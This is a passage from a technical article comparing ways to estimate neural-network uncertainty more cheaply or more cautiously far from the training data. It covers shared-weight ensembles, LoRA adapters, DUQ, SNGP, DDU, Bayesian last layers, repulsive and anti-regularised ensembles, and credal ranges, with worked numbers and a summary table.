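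Growing the ensemble from five members to ten or twenty shows whether more seeds reduce the number of errors on which all members agree. If that number soon levels off, training more members with new seeds wastes computing time, and the next thing to try is changing something other than the seed. Vieira and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with ten graph networks as with five.

The next step is to train a network with a different architecture and, if the members were pretrained, another from a different pretrained model. The new networks should be about as accurate as the old ones, because a less accurate network would disagree with them more often just by making more mistakes. Suppose the ensemble makes 200 unanimous errors. If a network trained from a new seed gets 10 of those cases right and one with a different architecture gets 80 right, the original architecture was responsible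 for many of the errors. If every design repeats the errors, the data or the labels are the more likely cause.

Comparing the ensemble with a distance-based score can help find inputs on which the members agree and are wrong. A simple score is the distance from an input to its nearest training examples, measured on the raw inputs or on features inside the network. An expert or a slow simulation should check a sample of the inputs that are far away by this score but get a unanimous prediction. If the predictions turn out to be right, the distance probably reflects something irrelevant to the task. If they are wrong, the ensemble needs a separate way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because disagreement among its members will not identify them.

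Distance scores can also miss new kinds of input. In the car study, the epistemic uncertainty of a Gaussian process on learned features separated estates from fastbacks with an AUROC of only 0.68, compared with 0.88 for the ensemble. The features may have placed the new shapes too close to the old ones for a distance score to detect them. Inputs that only the ensemble flags are therefore worth checking too.

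## Cheaper methods and methods more cautious far from the data

Five networks need about five times as much computation to train and run as one, and about five times as much storage, yet they may still not disagree more where data are missing. Few methods solve both problems. Sharing weights reduces the computation or storage an ensemble needs but usually makes its members more alike. Measuring distance from the training data can make a single network more cautious far from that data, although training it can take as much computation as training an ensemble.

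### Sharing weights between members

BatchEnsemble stores one full set of weights for all members and gives each member a small adjustment. In each layer, member m multiplies the shared weight from input j to output i by two numbers of its own:

$$W^{(m)}_{ij} = W_{ij}\, r^{(m)}_i\, s^{(m)}_j$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers, so five members need 1.01 million numbers instead of 5 million. This mainly saves storage, because the layer still computes five sets of outputs, although a graphics processor can do this in one batch. The members can only rescale the same connections, so they can differ much less than separate networks can.

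A multi-input multi-output network (MIMO) also saves computation. With three members, it takes three images at once and has three output layers. During training the images are unrelated, and each output layer has to classify its own image, so the network learns to process the images along partly separate paths. At prediction time it receives three copies of the same image, and the prediction is the average of its outputs. This takes little more computation than one ordinary pass, but the members must share the capacity of a single network.

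Packed-Ensembles use smaller members that share no weights. They divide each layer into groups of units with no connections between groups, so each member is a narrow network. Halving a layer's width cuts its weights to a quarter, so four half-width members have about as many weights as one full-width network. The members can differ freely, but each may be less accurate than a full-size network.

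A last-layer ensemble shares everything except the output layer. It adds very little compute, but different random starts may produce no variety among its members. If the shared features are fixed, training an output layer with weight decay amounts to penalised logistic regression, so every member reaches the same solution. To differ, the output layers then need different data, different losses or a penalty for being alike. Even then, if a fox and a dog have the same shared features, no output layer can tell them apart.

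Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that full networks that reach different regions of low loss give the strongest uncertainty estimates. A smaller ensemble is worth trying before a shared-weight method, because it needs no new code and keeps its members independent.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a trained ensemble. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because the ensemble has to be trained first, but each prediction then takes only one pass through one network.

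The simplest student learns only the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so it doesn't capture how much the members disagree. It learns 0.60 for blue whether all five members predicted 0.60 or three predicted 0.99 and two predicted 0.01. A more elaborate student outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities, so it can represent the spread of the members' predictions as well as their average.

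Both kinds of student learn the ensemble's behaviour only on the inputs used for distillation. If these are all ordinary training images, the student may not reproduce the ensemble's disagreement on unusual ones. Adding unlabelled or altered images can help, since the ensemble supplies the targets, but someone still has to choose images that resemble the unusual inputs expected in use.

### Adapters for large language models

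An adapter is a small trainable addition to a pretrained network whose original weights stay fixed. The common low-rank kind (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Five adapters add about 2% to the storage for that matrix, whereas keeping five full copies instead of one would add 400%. Generating an answer with all five adapters still takes about five times as much computation as using one.

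In the usual setup, B starts at zero, so every member begins as the same language model. The members then differ through the random values in A, the order of the examples and anything else the developer varies. Two findings on full fine-tuning suggest this variety is limited. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from one pretraining run shared errors that models from separate runs did not. In the 2026 ImageNet tests by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, ten networks fine-tuned from the same weights were hardly better than one at detecting images from similar but unfamiliar classes.

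Adapters change the pretrained model even less than full fine-tuning can, so the members of an adapter ensemble probably share at least as many errors as fully fine-tuned models do. The ensemble may still show which answers depend on the randomness of fine-tuning, but it is poorly suited to finding mistakes the base model learned in pretraining. Combining adapters on different base models makes more sense for finding those mistakes.

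### Distance to class centres

DUQ, the single network of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with distances. It turns an input x into a list of features f(x), and each class c has a matrix $W_c$ and a centre $e_c$ with n entries. The score for the class is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score, and a low highest score means high uncertainty. With the length scale σ of 0.1 that the researchers used for images, the score is 0.61 at a typical distance of 0.1 per entry, 0.14 at 0.2 and 0.01 at 0.3. The scores need not add up to one, so they can all be low, which lets DUQ signal that an input fits none of the classes. Softmax has no such option.

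Training treats membership in each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It pulls an example's features towards the centre of its own class and pushes them away from the other centres. Each centre is a running average of its class's features, updated slowly to keep training stable.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues timed one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary softmax network took 21 seconds, so an ensemble of five took 105. DUQ took 103 seconds, because it also calculates how its scores respond to small changes in the input. Without that step, it took 27 seconds. At prediction time, DUQ was 25% slower than a single softmax network but about four times faster than the ensemble.

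DUQ therefore saves storage and prediction time but almost no training time. By the same timings, a three-member ensemble would take 63 seconds, and it did about as well as DUQ in the researchers' test against SVHN house numbers. A small ensemble takes less computing time for someone who trains often and predicts rarely, but DUQ is better for a model that makes millions of predictions.

DUQ also cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. If a blurred digit lies 0.2 from the centres for both 3 and 8, its highest score is 0.14, the same as for a picture of a shoe that lies 0.2 from its nearest centre. Mukhoti and colleagues also report that DUQ's training did not converge on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

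### A Gaussian-process output layer

SNGP (spectral-normalised Gaussian process) replaces the last layer of a deep network with an approximate Gaussian process, which uses the features from the earlier layers to give a mean score and a variance for each input. The variance is small when the training set has examples with similar features and rises towards a fixed prior value when it has none.

A high variance then lowers the confidence. With two classes, a common approximation replaces the score gap g by

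$$z = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v}}$$

where v is the variance of the gap. A gap of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if the variance is 0.1 and 0.79 if it is 20. SNGP makes one pass through the network, and the output layer adds little work.

SNGP's final score still mixes ambiguity with lack of data. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, SNGP was as accurate as a softmax network but had a higher calibration error, 1.8% compared with 0.85%. It detected CIFAR-100 images better than the softmax network did and SVHN images slightly worse, so a distance-aware layer doesn't guarantee an improvement.

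### Feature density

DDU, proposed by Mukhoti and colleagues, leaves the softmax layer alone and adds a separate check after training:

1. Train a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, using an architecture that preserves distances reasonably well.
2. Run the training set through it once and record the features before the output layer.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the features of each class.
4. For a new input, add up the densities of these Gaussians, weighted by how common each class is.

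A low density means the input is unlike the training data. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. The method uses two scores because Gaussians that describe the features well generally don't give the best class probabilities.

Separate scores help most when many inputs are ambiguous. In one active-learning test, Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples, while a network that chose examples by softmax entropy never got much above 50%. Choosing by a deep ensemble's mutual information also worked well, but choosing by its predictive entropy did worse than DDU.

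DDU needs enough examples to estimate each Gaussian. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features a ResNet-50 produces. The sample covariance therefore cannot be inverted, and the density depends heavily on how the software corrects for this. That may partly explain why DDU did so poorly on similar but unfamiliar classes in the 2026 ImageNet tests.

### Why the features must not collapse

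All three methods measure distance between features, so they fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one. This is called feature collapse, and ordinary training encourages it. For example, a network that only has to separate cats from ships can rely on fur alone. It then gives a fox features close to those of a cat, so the distance is small and the network is confident.

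To prevent collapse, the features should change when the input changes, but not too violently. Mukhoti and colleagues express this as two bounds on the distance between any two inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps similar inputs together, which helps the network generalise.

DUQ penalises the gradient of its summed scores when the gradient's squared length differs from 1. This discourages scores that change too little or too much with the input. Without the penalty, DUQ's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.927 to 0.861, below that of an ordinary softmax network. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On two moons, penalising only large gradients did not help.

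SNGP and DDU combine residual connections with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If the output that a layer adds to its input changes by at most half as much as the input, the block shrinks distances by at most a factor of 2 and stretches them by at most a factor of 1.5. The guarantee is much weaker for a deep network, because ten such blocks could shrink distances by up to a factor of about 1,000 or stretch them by up to a factor of about 58.

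The lower bound also cannot hold for all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a ResNet-18 reduces it to 512 features, so some different images must get the same features. The hope is that the images that matter still get different ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the gradient penalty speculative, since the penalty controls the scores in only one direction around each input.

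Whether DDU beats an ensemble can depend on the architecture. Mukhoti and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a difficult set of unfamiliar objects. With a ResNet-50, DDU had an AUROC of 0.594, compared with 0.555 for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU had 0.517 and the ensemble 0.566. None of these scores is high enough for a useful detector, but they show that adding a density score to an arbitrary network can work less well than training two more copies of it.

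### A Bayesian last layer

Distance-aware methods usually require a suitable network from the start. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) instead adds uncertainty to an already trained network. The method keeps the network's features and replaces the last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained values. The Laplace method sets the width of the Gaussian from the curvature of the loss, so weights that the data determine poorly get a larger variance.

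With two classes, the prediction follows the formula for z above. Far from the data, the gap g grows in proportion to distance. The variance v grows with the square of distance, so the denominator also grows in proportion, and their ratio approaches a constant. The confidence cannot end up higher than

$$\text{logistic}\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

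Here μ contains the trained last-layer weights, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction, and the logistic function turns a gap into a probability. The predicted class never changes, because z is zero exactly where g is zero.

A limit below 1 can still be very high. Suppose the gap grows by 2 per unit of distance. If the standard deviation of that rate is 2, the confidence tends to 0.83, but if it is 0.5, the confidence tends to 0.998.

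Kristiadi and colleagues later found a way to bring the confidence down to an even split. They imagine adding infinitely many ReLU units with random weights, spaced evenly outward from the data. An input at distance x switches on all the units placed before it, and a unit at position c contributes a variance proportional to $(x-c)^2$. The total is

$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}$$

The variance now grows with the cube of distance, so the denominator of z outgrows the numerator, and z tends to zero. The researchers proved, under the usual approximations for the prediction, that every class then gets the same probability, whatever the number of classes. The extra units are a Gaussian process with a simple formula, so the software doesn't have to build them.

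The table continues the example with a slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column adds a variance of $x^3/30$.

| Distance | Trained network | Bayesian last layer | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.984 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.844 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.634 |

Even with the extension, the confidence first rises and then falls slowly. The theorem covers only the limit, so it guarantees little about an input at a distance of 10. To make the confidence fall sooner, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the extension to the network's internal features, where an unusual photograph may be far from the data even though its pixel values are ordinary.

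A Bayesian last layer adds little computation. Fitting one to a CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds with it and 1.2 without. Predicting the same test set with every layer Bayesian took 100 seconds or more.

In tests with two CIFAR-10 classes, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise images by 100. The last-layer method reduced average confidence on these images from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. But it also reduced confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%, which could easily be too low. Their theorem covers only two classes. With ten classes, the method failed on far-away noise for MNIST, where confidence stayed at 99.9%, but reduced confidence to 17.4% for CIFAR-10.

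Tuning can also matter a lot. When Kristiadi and colleagues tuned the extension on familiar data, it reduced the false positive rate for CIFAR-10 on ordinary unfamiliar images only from 29.8% to 29.6%. When they also used artificial noise images, the rate fell to 24.2%, but calibration became slightly worse. On MNIST, the extension cut the rate from 24.8% to 3.9% without any noise images. A deep ensemble had a rate of 51.0% on CIFAR-10, which was worse than a single network's 38.9%, so this result is not a good guide to what ensembles usually achieve.

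### Pushing the members apart

Other methods keep several full networks and try to make them disagree more where there are no data. Rewarding disagreement on the training images often harms large classifiers, so these methods encourage it on other inputs.

To push member k away from the earlier ones, the method that Tiulpin and Blaschko used on two moons adds a term to its loss that depends on its outputs $z_k$:

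$$\log \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{M}\,\text{average of } \lVert z_k(x) - z_j(x)\rVert^2\right)$$

The average is over random noise inputs with five times the variance of the data, and λ sets the strength of the push. This "greedy" training needs no real examples of unfamiliar images.

With 11 members trained on CIFAR-100, the average AUROC over ten unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.79 to 0.88 for one architecture and from 0.86 to 0.90 for another. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.01 to 0.03. These averages probably overstate the method's benefit, because four of the ten datasets were artificial noise or random blobs, which resemble the inputs used to make the members differ. When both methods trained their members in sequence, training took 70% to 90% longer than for an ordinary ensemble, which can also train its members in parallel. Prediction time was the same.

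Repulsive ensembles train the members together and add a term that pushes them apart, either in their weights or in their predictions. Separating the weights is easier but less reliable, since different weights can give the same predictions. Anchored ensembles are a milder variant in which weight decay pulls each member's weights towards their own random point instead of zero.

De Mathelin and colleagues train anti-regularised networks on the usual loss, and add a reward for large weights whenever that loss is below a threshold. This requires no comparison between members. In their regression experiments, they set the threshold 25% above an ordinary ensemble's validation loss.

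They show that in a linear model the extra weight goes to features that hardly vary in the training data, because a large weight there raises the loss much less than one on a feature that varies a lot. If one feature varies a tenth as much as another, its weight can have about 100 times the variance across ensemble members. The members then disagree strongly on a new input that differs from the training data in that feature.

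They tested this method on counting vehicles in traffic-camera images. On cameras absent from the training data, its average NLL was 3.64, compared with 6.04 for an ordinary ensemble, 6.03 for an anchored one and 5.05 for a repulsive one. On cameras in the training data, the NLL rose from 1.03 to 1.18. On images blurred by raindrops, the method did slightly worse than an ordinary ensemble.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers applied anti-regularisation only to fully connected layers on top of a pretrained network, because convolutional layers have fewer spare weights to enlarge. In the image classification experiments, as on two moons, they also replaced softmax with squared error and a score based on distance from the nearest label. For distinguishing clothing from handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.627 for an ordinary ensemble, 0.930 for an ensemble with squared error and the new score but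 without the large weights, and 0.974 for the full method. Most of the gain on that pair therefore came from changing the loss and the score, which is much simpler than anti-regularisation.

### Reporting a range of probabilities

A credal method reports a set of plausible probabilities instead of one average. The simplest version needs no new training. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class, and the set contains every distribution within those limits. The width of the set is the epistemic uncertainty, usually measured as the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.

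If five members give blue probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the range is 0.01 to 0.99. The highest entropy in that range is 1 bit, at 0.5, and the lowest is 0.08 bits, so the uncertainty is the difference, 0.92 bits. With three members at 0.99 and two at 0.01, the uncertainty is still 0.92 bits, but mutual information rises from 0.65 to 0.89 bits. A range therefore preserves a single member's disagreement in a large ensemble, where an average would dilute it, but one badly trained member can also set the range for every input. Some credal methods discard extreme predictions for this reason.

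Ranges do not add information about errors that all members share. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) try to make members disagree more by giving them different assumptions about how future data will differ from the training data. Each member trains on a different number of the highest-loss examples in each batch. With five members and batches of 128, the members use the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and all 128 examples. The hardest examples often come from groups that are rare in training and could be more common later.

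The table shows the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images with 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. It separates the effect of the training from the effect of the score.

| Score | Ordinary training | Training on hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.906 | 0.916 |
| Entropy range | 0.916 | 0.925 |

Each change added about 0.01, and the score change requires no training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 95.7% to 96.4%. Wrong labels are a danger because they also produce high losses, but with 20% of the labels wrong, the AUROC was still 0.836, compared with 0.817 for ranges from an ordinary ensemble.

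Training five members this way took about 5% longer than ordinary training. The slowdown was larger after training, because finding the highest and lowest entropy requires solving a small optimisation problem for every image. This took 116 seconds on a test for which the networks' predictions took 1.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of six scores showed that ranges do not always beat ordinary scores, so someone with an existing ensemble can compute both on validation data and keep the range only if it helps.

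### Choosing by need

The costs in the table are relative to one ordinary network unless stated otherwise.

| Need | Method | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less storage | BatchEnsemble | Little extra storage; computation for every member | Members share nearly all their weights |
| One pass per prediction | MIMO or Packed-Ensembles | About one network | Less capacity for each member |
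| One pass, with an ensemble already trained | Distillation | One more training run | Can lose the disagreement |
| Several versions of a large language model | Adapters | About 0.4% more storage per member for a typical matrix; one pass each | Errors from shared pretraining |
| Uncertainty that rises with distance | DUQ | Training like five networks; prediction 25% slower | Confuses ambiguous with unfamiliar inputs |
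| The same, with a softmax classifier | SNGP or DDU | About one network; DDU adds a pass over the training data | Fails if features collapse |
| Less confidence far from the data, without retraining | Bayesian last layer, with or without the extension | Seconds to fit on CIFAR-10 | Sensitive to tuning; slow effect at moderate distances |
| More disagreement off the data | Greedy or anti-regularised ensemble | All members; greedy training takes 70–90% longer than an ordinary ensemble | Depends on the chosen noise, or on replacing softmax |
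| Sensitivity to a lone dissenting member | Credal range | All members, plus slow scoring | One bad member can set the range |
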